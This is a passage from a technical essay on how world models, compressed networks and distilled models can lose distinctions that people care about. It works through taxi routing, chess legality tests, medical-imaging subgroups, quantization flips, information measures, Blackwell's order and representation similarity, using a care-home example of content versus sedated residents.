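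Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own symbol, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise to the past positions during training. What their models learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, a model represented the shape of the orbit almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and force less well (about 0.9). With two, it represented force almost perfectly (0.999) and the shape less well (about 0.9).

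The version with 100 positions made better predictions because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than calculating forces from two points. Someone who chose between these models by prediction error would pick the one that represents force less accurately, which is a good choice for predicting where a planet will be next month but a poor one for learning about forces.

Researchers also disagree about what the taxi results mean. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) finds a highly faithful map of Manhattan inside the random-walk model and attributes the bad routes to the mechanisms that locate the taxi on this map and guide it. If so, the strange street map drawn from the model's routes reflects poor navigation, and the model's own map may be fine. This makes no difference to a passenger who follows the directions, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to translate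 her values into the model's states, because a faithful map has a separate place for every intersection she cares about.

Changing the training objective can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compares four objectives on the random-walk routes. The model that also learned to predict its own next internal state was best at producing valid routes between unfamiliar places, even when detours replaced 75% of its turns.

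Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, criticise the taxi study's metrics for depending on an arbitrary probability threshold. Their own test uses chess and needs no threshold. An opponent plays legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply, and a single illegal reply shows that the model does not follow the rules reliably. They tested 24 models, trained on six collections of games with four training methods. The models trained on the largest collections made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games, but the opponents provoked illegal replies from all 24 models.

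The strongest opponent looked for positions in which the model gave a high probability to an illegal move. It succeeded in 97% of games against a model that had learned next-move prediction from 10 million random games. A model trained on 16 million human games did better after familiar openings, but the opponent still succeeded in 67% of games after 20 random opening moves and in 86% after 60. Many models also became unreliable once a game went past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Since a move's legality does not depend on how long the game has lasted, these models were splitting positions by an irrelevant feature.

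### Averages over common cases

The games and maps have known rules, so a tester can list the true states. Most practical settings have no such list, so testers rely on average accuracy over a sample of cases. In the care home, a program that labels every resident "content" is 99% accurate but misses every sedated resident.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes this problem in medical imaging, where a single label often covers several different conditions. "Lung cancer", for example, includes both solid and subsolid tumours. The study measured the effect by adding more detailed labels, having people examine the errors, and using an algorithm to look for groups of similar cases. It found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups.

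Suppose one cancer in ten is subsolid, and a program detects 95% of solid tumours and 75% of subsolid ones. Its overall detection rate is 93%. A second program that detected every solid tumour but only half of the subsolid ones would have an overall rate of 95%. A hospital that compared only the overall rates would prefer the second program, even if subsolid tumours were the ones doctors were most likely to miss without help.

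Reporting results for each subgroup solves this only if someone has recorded the subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that dividing cases by recorded attributes misses differences in the image signal that clinical logs don't contain. Grouping cases by the network's own internal features can miss differences too, because training encourages the network to ignore those that don't help with its task. Some training methods aim to improve results for the worst-off group, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that they generally assume developers can already identify the groups, at least approximately.

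Averages can also mislead when neural networks are compressed. Developers often consider a compressed model equivalent to the original if its accuracy has hardly changed. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) raised this issue early. More recent work focuses on language models and quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared individual answers before and after applying several compression methods to models mainly from the Llama 2 and Yi families. On seven standard tests, six quantization methods changed accuracy by no more than about 2%, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step math problems, two quantization methods flipped between 12% and 30% of answers. In general, roughly as many answers changed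 from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so accuracy changed little.

These changes cancel even though a multiple-choice question has more wrong answers than right ones. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities of a model's two most probable options. The noise from compression changes an answer more easily when the gap is small. For the largest Llama 2 model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit compression method changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. A wrong answer that changes has roughly a one-in-three chance or better of becoming right.

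Measures that compare the two models directly do detect such changes. On MMLU, the rank correlation between the flip rate and KL divergence was 0.981. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes a later study of 802 altered copies of 19 models, which relates total variation to how often a model's top answer changes. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), total variation and the rate of these changes are close to equal on average. *Sirius-Tiamat* also cites a study of two models in which restarting the system or changing the batch size flipped some answers. Testers should therefore measure this background rate before attributing every flip to compression.

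Other measures of what compression preserves can disagree with one another. *SemanticFold* (2026) shortens the sequences that a language model processes internally, and finds that likelihood, closeness of outputs and task accuracy are not interchangeable. On 50 prompts, one model ran normally both with and without the shortening, but the two versions produced the same first token (a word or piece of a word) for only 31 prompts and the same whole continuation for only 9.

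Flips matter more directly in reward models, which score answers by how much people would prefer them. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested 30 combinations of reward model and quantization method. In every combination, at least 88.9% of flips occurred where the original gap between the two scores was less than twice the typical quantization noise. Another small reward model changed 2.68% of its decisions while its accuracy fell by 0.34 percentage points, a drop too small to rule out chance.

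This is reassuring if a small gap between scores means that people find the two answers almost equally good, because a flip then does little harm. But a reward model that merges content residents with sedated ones will also give them nearly the same score. The gap is then small because of the merge, and a flip may seriously harm the person.

### Sampling the pairs that a person values differently

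None of these scores reflects how much a distinction matters. Accuracy and average KL divergence weight each case by how often it occurs. The flip rate gives every changed answer the same weight. The distinction metric samples states uniformly, so busy places like Times Square get no extra weight, but a distinction nobody cares about still counts as much as one that could save a life.

One simple change would be to test distinction only on pairs of states that a particular person values differently. The content/sedated and warm/cool models of the care home can illustrate this, using scores from counting pairs, not from an experiment.

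| Pairs in the test | Content/sedated model | Warm/cool model |
|---|---|---|
| All six pairs | 4 of 6 (0.67) | 4 of 6 (0.67) |
| The four pairs that differ in value | 4 of 4 (1.00) | 2 of 4 (0.50) |
| The two pairs that differ only in the resident's condition | 2 of 2 (1.00) | 0 of 2 (0.00) |

The two models get the same score when the test includes all pairs. When it includes only the valued pairs, the second model scores lower than the first, but it still gets two of the four right because those two also differ in temperature. The tester has to hold everything else fixed to see that this model cannot distinguish contentment from sedation at all.

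The effect can be much larger when there are many states. Suppose a wheelchair user cares about ten pairs of neighbouring intersections in Manhattan, because only one intersection in each pair has a step-free station entrance. A model that merges the two intersections in all ten pairs, and makes no other mistakes, scores zero on those pairs. It still distinguishes more than 99.9999% of the map's roughly 10.5 million pairs of intersections, and a random sample of 1,000 pairs has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including any of the ten.

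Valued pairs alone would not repair the distinction metric, because the list of states it uses may already merge the two situations in a pair. Under the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two situations are the same state if they allow the same continuations. In the care home, both "still" and "moving" are always possible, with probabilities far above the 1% threshold. The smallest automaton therefore has a single state for content and sedated residents. Model A would get a perfect compression score, and the tester would have no pair of states to use in the distinction test.

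The tester would instead have to take the states from the person's own model and compare how probable each reading is, not just which readings are possible. Her model's forecasts for content and sedated residents differ by 0.10 in total variation, while model A's are identical. If the sensor did not respond to sedation, the tester would need other evidence of how a model represents a resident's condition.

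Some tests of AI agents already check whether an action succeeds, which is a distinction that matters to someone. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, separates the accuracy of a model's predictions from its usefulness for a task. One measure it describes is what share of the action sequences that succeed in the model also succeed in the real environment. This share stays high in structured environments but can drop in open-ended ones.

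*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) deals with robot world models that are poor at telling successful actions from failed ones. Its remedy is to replay demonstrations with changes that make them fail, check that they do fail, and train the model on the results. For the same amount of data, training on these failures worked better than training on new failures from the robot's own attempts. The experiments also supported keeping successful replays of the same demonstrations, so that the training data includes closely matched successes and failures. The study warns that a less optimistic model is not necessarily repaired, because it could predict failure more often overall and still be unable to tell which actions will fail.

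## Amount of information and usefulness of information

Information theory measures, in bits, how much one variable reveals about another, so a bit about a room's temperature counts as much as a bit about whether the resident is sedated.

The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), is the sum over its values of probability × log₂(1/probability). The mutual information of X and Y is the average amount by which learning Y reduces the entropy of X:

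I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains. Mutual information is the same in both directions, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

The variation of information is a distance between two partitions, P and Q, equal to H(P | Q) + H(Q | P). The first term is the number of bits, on average, that someone who knows a situation's group in Q still needs to identify its group in P, and the second term is the same quantity with P and Q swapped. If every situation can occur, the distance is zero only when the partitions are the same.

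In the care home, the four-state partition has an entropy of 1.081 bits. The table compares it with the two coarser partitions.

| Partition | Merges | Bits kept | Distance from the four-state partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm/cool (model A) | content with sedated | 1 | 0.081 |
| Content/sedated (the person's model) | warm with cool | 0.081 | 1 |

By this measure, model A is an excellent summary of the four states, keeping 93% of the information, while the person's own model keeps only 7%. The ranking depends only on how often each state occurs. Half the rooms are warm, and an even split has the highest entropy of any two-way split. Merging content with sedated would lose only 0.011 bits if one resident in a thousand were sedated, but 1 bit if half were, the same as merging warm with cool. These figures don't depend on what the person cares about, so they would be the same if the person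 cared only about heating bills.

The distance between the two coarse partitions is 1.081 bits, the largest possible for partitions with these entropies. Variation of information therefore correctly shows that model A and the person's model share no information, but it is a poor guide to which details of the four-state model someone can safely drop.

Mutual information places an upper limit on value. If a signal carries I nats about the state, then by the argument behind the Pinsker limit it can raise the best expected utility by at most R × √(I / 2), where R is the range of U. A resident's condition carries 0.056 nats, so learning it adds at most 17% of the range. The true maximum is 1% of the range, because only one resident in a hundred would get different treatment. Expected utility also depends on frequency, so weighting by frequency is partly right. But mutual information sets no lower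 limit on value, and a full bit about temperature can add nothing to expected utility.

### The information bottleneck

In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) proposed a way to keep only relevant information. They note that Claude Shannon's original theory deliberately left out a message's value to its recipient. Rate distortion theory, an older approach to compression, requires someone to specify in advance how bad each error is. Tishby and colleagues point out that people often cannot do this, and that rating errors arbitrarily amounts to selecting features arbitrarily.

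Their method asks for a target variable Y instead. It looks for a compressed description Z of the situation X that minimises

I(Z; X) − β × I(Z; Y).

The parameter β sets how many bits of description to accept for each bit of information about the target, Y. At β = 0, the best description puts every situation in one group, and as β grows, the description can become arbitrarily detailed. The information about Y lost by putting a situation in a group depends on the KL divergence between their predictions for Y. Merging two situations that predict the same Y therefore loses no information about Y, even if a person values them very differently.

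If the target is a single reading of the motion sensor, the warm/cool split is never worth making, since temperature does not affect the reading. The content/sedated split adds 0.081 bits to the description and 0.00029 bits of information about the reading, so it is worth making only if β is above about 280. In a ward where half the residents are sedated, that threshold would be about 137.

That calculation compares the full split with no split. A description can also be partial, for example by flagging a few residents who are probably sedated and leaving everyone else in one group. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) studies the value of β below which the best description keeps nothing. A change in the share of sedated residents also changes the predicted readings, and both changes can be measured in KL divergence. The threshold is 1 divided by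 the largest possible ratio of the change in the readings to the change in the share. In the care home it is about 233. Descriptions near this threshold flag very few residents, about 99% of whom are sedated.

This kind of threshold also appears in trained networks. Wu and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s after flipping 20% of the labels at random. Below β = 3.25 the networks did no better than guessing, and above it accuracy rose sharply. With noisier labels, the threshold could reach about 500. They also found that large groups with distinctive, reliable labels lower the threshold. Among all ten digits, the group that a network would separate first consisted of easily recognisable 1s. Sedated residents are a small group with an unreliable signal, so a bottleneck aimed at the sensor would separate them late, if at all.

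Changing the target changes the result completely, even though the residents, the rooms and the method stay the same.

| Target | Warm/cool split pays if | Content/sedated split pays if |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | never | β > about 280 |
| Room temperature | β > 1 | never |
| Resident's condition | never | β > 1 |

Tishby and colleagues say that the target determines which features are relevant. Their example is recorded speech, where someone might want to keep either the words or the speaker's identity. They also assume that the joint probabilities of X and Y are available. To use a resident's condition as the target, someone must already have a variable for it and enough records to estimate how it relates to everything else. The bottleneck can then preserve the distinction, but people have to decide beforehand that it matters.

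Even when the target is what people value, the method can merge states that differ greatly in value. *Partial information decomposition* (Kolchinsky, 2024) describes a version that maximises information about the target under a fixed limit on the description. Suppose 50% of residents are content, 49% are bored and 1% are sedated, with values of 1, 0.9 and 0. The target is the value itself, and the limit is 1 bit. One best solution separates content residents from everyone else, which merges bored residents with sedated ones. This gives 1 bit of information about value, the most the limit allows. Separating sedated residents from the rest would give only 0.081 bits, although sedated residents differ much more in value from the others than content and bored residents differ from each other.

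### Blackwell's theorem

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, distinguishes how much information a signal contains from how useful it is for a particular decision. It then introduces a criterion for comparing sources that doesn't depend on a particular utility function, which is that one source must be at least as useful as another for every decision. The statistician David Blackwell worked out in the early 1950s when a source meets this criterion.

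Let s be the state, and let X₁ and X₂ be two sources that give signals about it. X₁ is a garbling of X₂ if someone could produce its signals by adding noise to those of X₂, without looking at the state again. In symbols, there must be probabilities λ(x₁ | x₂), the same in every state, such that

P(x₁ | s) = Σ λ(x₁ | x₂) × P(x₂ | s), summed over the values of x₂.

Blackwell's theorem states that X₁ is a garbling of X₂ if and only if the best expected utility with X₂ is at least as high as with X₁ for every set of actions and every utility function.

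*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains why one direction is easy to prove. If adding noise to X₂ produces X₁, a person who has X₂ can add the noise herself and act as she would have acted on X₁, so she never does worse. It is harder to prove the converse, that if no such noise exists, X₁ is strictly better for at least one decision.

If two sources each report which group of a partition the situation belongs to, one report is a garbling of the other exactly when the other's partition refines its own. By the theorem, the four-state report is therefore at least as good for everyone as the row report or the column report. Neither the row partition nor the column partition refines the other, so this test doesn't rank their reports and doesn't support the idea that model A is the better summary.

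Another general test compares sources by mutual information. One source is more capable than another if it carries at least as much information about the state for every probability distribution over states. Adding noise to a signal never increases its information, so a source is always at least as capable as its garblings. But Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, notes that one source can be more capable than another without the other being a garbling of it.

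Suppose a blood test for sedation gives the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise gives no result. A nurse's check always gives an answer, which is right 90% of the time whether or not the resident is sedated. The blood test carries more information for any mix of sedated and unsedated residents. In a ward where half are sedated, it carries 0.6 bits and the nurse's check carries 0.53.

Someone who has to label every resident in that ward would still prefer the nurse's check, because 90% of its labels are right. With the blood test, she would have to guess whenever the test failed, and 80% of her labels would be right. If she could leave residents unlabelled, and each wrong label did ten times as much harm as a right one did good, she would instead use the blood test and label only the residents with a result.

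### When less information is more useful

Rauh and colleagues give an example in which deliberately blurring one source produces a more useful one. Their states are abstract, so the labels here come from the running example. Suppose a resident is away for the day, content, or sedated, and two sensors each read 0 or 1. These are the joint probabilities.

| State | X₁ | X₂ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
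| Away | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Content | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Away | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Content | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Sedated | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

A nurse sees the reading from one sensor and then either leaves the resident alone or calls a doctor. Leaving the resident alone is worth 1 if she is content, and calling a doctor is worth 1 if she is sedated. Every other combination of action and state is worth 0, including both actions when the resident is away.

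The table determines how much information each sensor carries. Before any reading, the probabilities of away, content and sedated are 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4, so their entropy is 1.561 bits.

- **X₁.** After a reading of 0, away and content are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit. After a reading of 1, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which leaves 1.5 bits. The two readings are equally common, so the average is 1.25 bits and X₁ carries 0.311 bits.
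- **X₂.** After a reading of 0, the probabilities of away and content are 3/4 and 1/4, which leaves 0.811 bits. After a reading of 1, content and sedated are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit. The average is 0.906 bits, so X₂ carries 0.656 bits.

The preprint gives about 0.415 bits for the entropy after X₂ reads 0, which appears to be a slip.

With X₁, the nurse's best rule is to leave the resident in peace after a 0 and call a doctor after a 1. Each choice succeeds half the time, so her expected utility is 1/2. With X₂, leaving the resident in peace after a 0 succeeds a quarter of the time, and either action after a 1 succeeds half the time, so her expected utility is 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/8.

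| | No sensor | X₁ | X₂ | State known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits about the state | 0 | 0.311 | 0.656 | 1.561 |
| Best expected utility | 3/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 5/8 |

A nurse who saw neither sensor and never disturbed the resident would also get 3/8. X₂ is therefore useless for this decision, even though it carries more than twice as much information as X₁.

This is because X₂ mostly reveals whether the resident is away, and if she is, neither action makes any difference. X₂ reads 1 with probability 0 if she is away, 2/3 if she is content and 1 if she is sedated, so content and sedated residents often produce the same reading. For X₁ the probabilities are 1/3, 1/3 and 1. Merging "away" and "content" in X₂, and giving both their average probability of a 1, produces X₁. This coarse-graining lowers the probability for "content" from 2/3 to 1/3, which makes "content" easier to tell from "sedated".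 It also makes "away" and "content" indistinguishable, but that doesn't make the nurse's choices any worse.

Blurring the input can therefore help a decision. Merging two states before the reading changes how the sensor responds to each of them, which may happen to separate the states that matter. Blurring the output never helps, because noise added to X₂'s reading affects all states alike.

Rauh and colleagues also present X₂ as more capable than X₁, but this holds only if X₁'s response probabilities are recalculated whenever the distribution of states changes. X₁ carries 0.459 bits and X₂ carries 0.191 if those probabilities stay fixed, the residents are never away, and content and sedated are equally likely. This doesn't affect the comparison in the table, and the blood test still shows that a more capable source can be less useful.

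Another example from Rauh and colleagues resembles a world model that makes a bad merge. The three states are equally likely, and the nurse must decide whether to take the resident on an outing. An outing is worth 1 if the resident is content, −1 if she is sedated and 0 if she is away. X₂ now shows without error whether the resident is away, but it merges the content and sedated states. X₁ is noisy and reads 0 half the time if she is away or content, and never if she is sedated.

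X₂ carries 0.918 bits and is again worth nothing, because an outing for a resident who is present has an expected value of zero. X₁ carries only 0.252 bits but is worth 1/6, because a reading of 0 rules out sedation and makes an outing safe. A nurse who wants to plan outings should therefore prefer X₁, even though it is noisy and X₂ is completely accurate.

These results do not mean that people should generally prefer a simulated or blurred signal to the original. Rauh and colleagues point out that observing the merged state directly would be better than using either sensor. In the doctor example, a nurse who knew only whether the resident was sedated would get 5/8, as much as if she knew the exact state.

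### Does Blackwell's order solve the problem?

Blackwell's order, unlike mutual information, can guarantee that one model's report is at least as useful as another's, whatever a person values. The guarantee holds when the second report is a garbling of the first, meaning that adding noise to the first could produce it. A computer can check whether such noise exists by solving a linear programme, which is usually easy for a modest number of states and signals.

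The person must also know how to read the report. Bertschinger and Rauh (2013) note in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* that to choose well, she needs to know the prior probabilities of the states and the probability of each signal in each state. Without this information, a report in unfamiliar variables may be useless to her even if it is the best available in principle.

A more serious limitation is that many pairs of sources cannot be ranked. For yes-or-no decisions, Bertschinger and Rauh describe each source by the response patterns it makes possible, where a pattern is the probability of acting in each state. If X₁ is a garbling of X₂, every pattern possible with X₁ is also possible with X₂. Two sources are therefore incomparable if each allows a pattern that the other does not. The nurse's check can flag 90% of sedated residents and 10% of content ones, while flagging as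 many sedated residents with the blood test would require flagging 30% of content ones. But the blood test can flag 60% of sedated residents and no content ones, and the nurse's check cannot.

The problem gets worse as the number of states grows. Suppose two tests each give a "yes" or "no", and each has a random probability of "yes" in each state. With two states, two-thirds of such pairs can be ranked. With three or more, the chance is zero, because one test is a garbling of the other only if its probability of "yes" is a straight-line function of the other's across all states, which random probabilities satisfy only by coincidence.

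A sensible upgrade can fail the test for this reason. Suppose the care home replaces its motion sensor with a far more sensitive one that also responds very slightly to temperature.

| | Content, warm | Content, cool | Sedated, warm | Sedated, cool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old sensor reads "still" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| New sensor reads "still" | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gain from acting, for an unusual person | 79 | −80 | 1 | 0 |

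The old sensor is not a garbling of the new one, because adding noise to the new sensor's readings cannot remove their slight response to temperature while keeping their response to sedation. By Blackwell's theorem, someone must therefore be better off with the old sensor, and the last row describes such a person. If the four situations are equally likely, acting whenever the old sensor reads "still" gains her 0.025 on average, while no rule based on the new sensor gains her anything. Her stakes in the temperature of content residents are very unusual, about eighty times as large as her stake in sedation, but one such person is enough to keep the new sensor from ranking above the old one.

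*Testing Single Crossing Property with Stochastic Choice Data* (2025) calls Blackwell's order "severely partial" and notes that restricting the class of utility functions allows more comparisons. The usual example is the Lehmann order. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) explains that the Lehmann order covers only decisions where someone can rank both the states and the actions from low to high, and where choosing a higher action pays off more as the state rises. Higher signals must also favour higher states.

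If the four situations are ordered from left to right as in the table, the new sensor is at least as good as the old one for every decision in which stronger responses become more valuable towards the right. This condition excludes the unusual person, because her gains fall, rise and fall again. But the order places a content resident in a cool room between a content resident in a warm room and a sedated one, which is a judgement about what people could reasonably want. Data about the sensors can't settle that judgement.

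Such restrictions do not always preserve the link between usefulness and noise. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) shows that an order can be interpreted in terms of both only if it comes from a class of value functions that is closed under taking maxima. For any two functions of a person's beliefs in such a class, the class also contains the function that takes the larger of their values at each belief. A person who can choose between two decisions after seeing the signal has a value function of this kind.

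*Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) proposes another weaker order, which keeps all of Blackwell's rankings and adds more. A source is at the top of that order if its results identify the exact distribution of states. The old motion sensor meets this condition for content and sedated residents, because the share of residents who are sedated can be calculated from the overall frequency of "still" readings. That is enough for a regulator who wants to know how common sedation is, but little help to a nurse who must decide which resident needs a doctor.

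Blackwell's order is also difficult to use for identifying what two models have in common. One candidate is the most useful source that is a garbling of both models. Such a source always exists when there are only two states, but Bertschinger and Rauh prove that with three or more there may be no single best one. Two models can then share several useful sources that the order does not rank against each other.

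Blackwell's guarantee covers every utility function defined over a given list of states. If the list contains only "warm" and "cool", no report can be better than model A's for decisions that depend only on those states. But the guarantee doesn't cover someone who cares about sedation, because her utility depends on a distinction the list omits.

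## Similar representations, different distinctions

Blackwell's order compares reports about states that someone has already listed, but a neural network has no such list. Each layer turns an input into a row of numbers, one for each neuron, called the layer's representation of that input. If a network distinguishes contented residents from sedated ones, the difference must appear somewhere in these numbers. Researchers therefore often run two networks on the same inputs and compare their representations.

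Researchers can't compare two networks neuron by neuron, because the networks may have different numbers of neurons, and neuron 12 in one need not correspond to neuron 12 in the other. Every similarity measure has to ignore some differences between representations and count the rest.

A linear probe is the simplest tool for checking whether a representation contains a distinction. A researcher labels each input "content" or "sedated" and fits a weighted sum of the activations (the neurons' outputs) to predict the label. If the probe also predicts the labels of new inputs accurately, the representation contains the distinction in an easily readable form.

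Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) needs no labels. It finds a weighted sum of one network's neurons and a weighted sum of the other's that are as strongly correlated as possible across the inputs. Then it finds another pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The average of these correlations is a common similarity score. It equals 1 if an invertible linear transformation turns one representation into the other, so rotating a representation or stretching it in any direction doesn't change the score.

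Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each network and then compares the two tables of similarities. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, give the formula for the linear version. Let A and B hold the two networks' activations, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input, after subtracting each neuron's average. Then

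CKA = ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ × ‖BBᵀ‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or multiplying all of it by the same number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching one direction does not. The Procrustes distance, an older measure, rotates one representation to lie as close as possible to the other and reports the distance that remains.

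Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers join the first layers of network A to the last layers of network B with a small linear layer, and train only that layer. If the combined network is at least as accurate as B, they count A and B as compatible.

### Close outputs with unrelated representations

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied a family of networks that includes GPT-2 and many image classifiers. Such a network turns an input x into a vector f(x), the embedding, and has a vector g(y), the unembedding, for each possible output y. The probability of y is

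P(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summed over all outputs y′.

The dot product f(x)·g(y) is large when both vectors are long and point in similar directions.

Suppose two of these networks have embeddings of the same size and give exactly the same probabilities for every input and output. Under a mild condition, an invertible linear transformation then turns one network's embeddings into the other's. This result is called linear identifiability. It holds because the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of outputs y and y₀ equals f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), so each y gives one linear equation for f(x). If the embedding has M numbers and M of these equations are independent, the probabilities and the unembeddings together determine f(x). Since both networks give the same probabilities, one fixed matrix converts between their embeddings.

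The condition is that the embeddings don't all lie in a lower-dimensional part of the space available, and that the unembeddings don't either. Language models can easily meet it because they have far more outputs (about 50,000 in GPT-2) than embedding dimensions.

Exact agreement therefore preserves any distinction that a linear probe can detect in the embeddings. If a probe on one network separates sedated residents from content ones, a probe on the other can separate them equally well.

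Nielsen and colleagues prove that this protection disappears if the networks agree only up to a small KL divergence, however small. Their proof constructs a pair of networks:

1. In the first network, all unembeddings have the same length, ρ, and point in different directions. Each input's embedding lies closest in angle to the unembedding of its most probable output.
2. The second network has the same unembedding vectors but assigns them to different outputs. Each embedding moves so that it keeps its angle to the vector of its most probable output.
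3. The length ρ then grows. Both networks give the same output a probability closer and closer to 1, so the divergence between them falls towards zero. The embeddings do not change, and for some reassignments no linear transformation connects them.

The measurements from a simulated pair follow this pattern.

| Length ρ | 3 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.8866 | 0.2230 | 0.0055 | 0.0001 |
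| Average canonical correlation | 0.0006 | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.0010 |

At ρ = 18 the divergence is half the care-home figure of 0.0002 nats, yet the embeddings have almost no linear relationship.

KL divergence weights each output by its probability, so outputs that are very unlikely under both networks barely affect it. The embeddings, however, depend on the log-probabilities of all outputs. Suppose two networks label a photo of a resident in an armchair. The first gives "reading" a probability of 0.999, "dozing" 0.0009 and "sedated" 0.0001, and the second swaps the last two figures. The KL divergence between them is only 0.0018 nats, but "dozing" is nine times as probable as "sedated" in the first network and one-ninth as probable in the second.

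Reassigning the vectors doesn't merge anything by itself. Each group of inputs with the same top output stays separate from the other groups, so a person could still recover every distinction between groups by relabelling them. The reassignment does lose the linear translation between the networks, and whatever the first network encoded in which groups were neighbours. Distinctions within a group can also be lost. When ρ is large, the top output has a probability near 1 wherever in the group an embedding lies, so a second network could put the whole group at a single point and the divergence would still be tiny.

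Nielsen and colleagues also trained classifiers with two-number embeddings on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories. Two training runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in the other.

This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the two networks' predictions were not close. The KL divergence between them was 1.13 nats in one direction and 1.12 in the other, more than 5,000 times the care-home figure. The experiment still shows that networks with equal scores can have different representations, so comparing models by test loss alone can miss these differences.

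Closeness between two networks' predictions does imply similar representations when it is measured by the log-likelihood variance distance of Nielsen and colleagues. This distance compares log-probabilities without weighting outputs by how probable they are. It rescales the log-probabilities, measures how much the gap between the networks varies across inputs and across outputs, and keeps the largest result. If the distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations (from 0 to 1) is at most 2Mε. For the simulated pair, the distance stays near 1.32 while KL divergence falls almost to zero.

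The bound is informative only if ε is below 0.25 for embeddings of two numbers, or below 0.0005 for embeddings of 1,000 numbers. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55.

Training may still produce similar representations, even though nothing guarantees it. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks on a simple task with two-dimensional inputs. The networks' layers had between 16 and 256 neurons, with up to 20 random starts for each width, and only networks with more than 90% accuracy were kept. The wider networks had more similar representations and closer predictions, as measured by the new distance, and varied less from one start to the next. This supports the idea that larger models tend to agree, although these networks were tiny by current standards.

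### Copying predictions without copying concepts

Distillation is a common way to make a copy of a network that is smaller or needs less compute. A student network learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities, usually by minimising KL divergence. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the teacher's concepts.

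Their most informative experiment used synthetic bird images from 33 classes. Each image also had one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour. The teacher learned both the classes and the attributes, and a linear probe could read either from its embeddings. The students learned only from the teacher's outputs for the classes. Some minimised KL divergence, while others minimised the difference between the two networks' logits, the scores f(x)·g(y) that a network converts to probabilities.

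| | Class accuracy | Probe accuracy for the attribute | Average canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit difference | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit difference | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would give an accuracy of about 0.03. The student trained on KL divergence predicts the class slightly more accurately than its teacher, but a birdwatcher who cared about crest colour could learn almost nothing about it from a linear probe of the student. A more complicated probe might still recover the attribute.

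The logit-trained students also had a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise that divergence. The experiment therefore compares training methods and doesn't isolate the effect of a small divergence.

Nielsen and colleagues show that KL divergence limits the logit difference if every output has at least some minimum probability, τ. But the limit on the average squared difference is 4 × (log τ)² / τ times the divergence. If τ is one in a million, a divergence of 0.0002 nats guarantees only an average squared difference below about 150,000. With that τ, networks with 33 outputs could not exceed this limit whatever their divergence.

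A small logit difference gives a more useful guarantee. If a linear probe can read a concept from the teacher, the best linear probe on the student has an error of at most a constant times the squared logit difference. The constant depends on how the concept relates to the teacher's unembeddings, so the bound is tighter for some concepts than for others. The error and the logit difference are both averages over inputs, so the guarantee is weak for rare cases such as sedated residents. Nielsen and colleagues also note that matching logits forces the student to copy the teacher's logits for unlikely outputs, which may be mostly noise.

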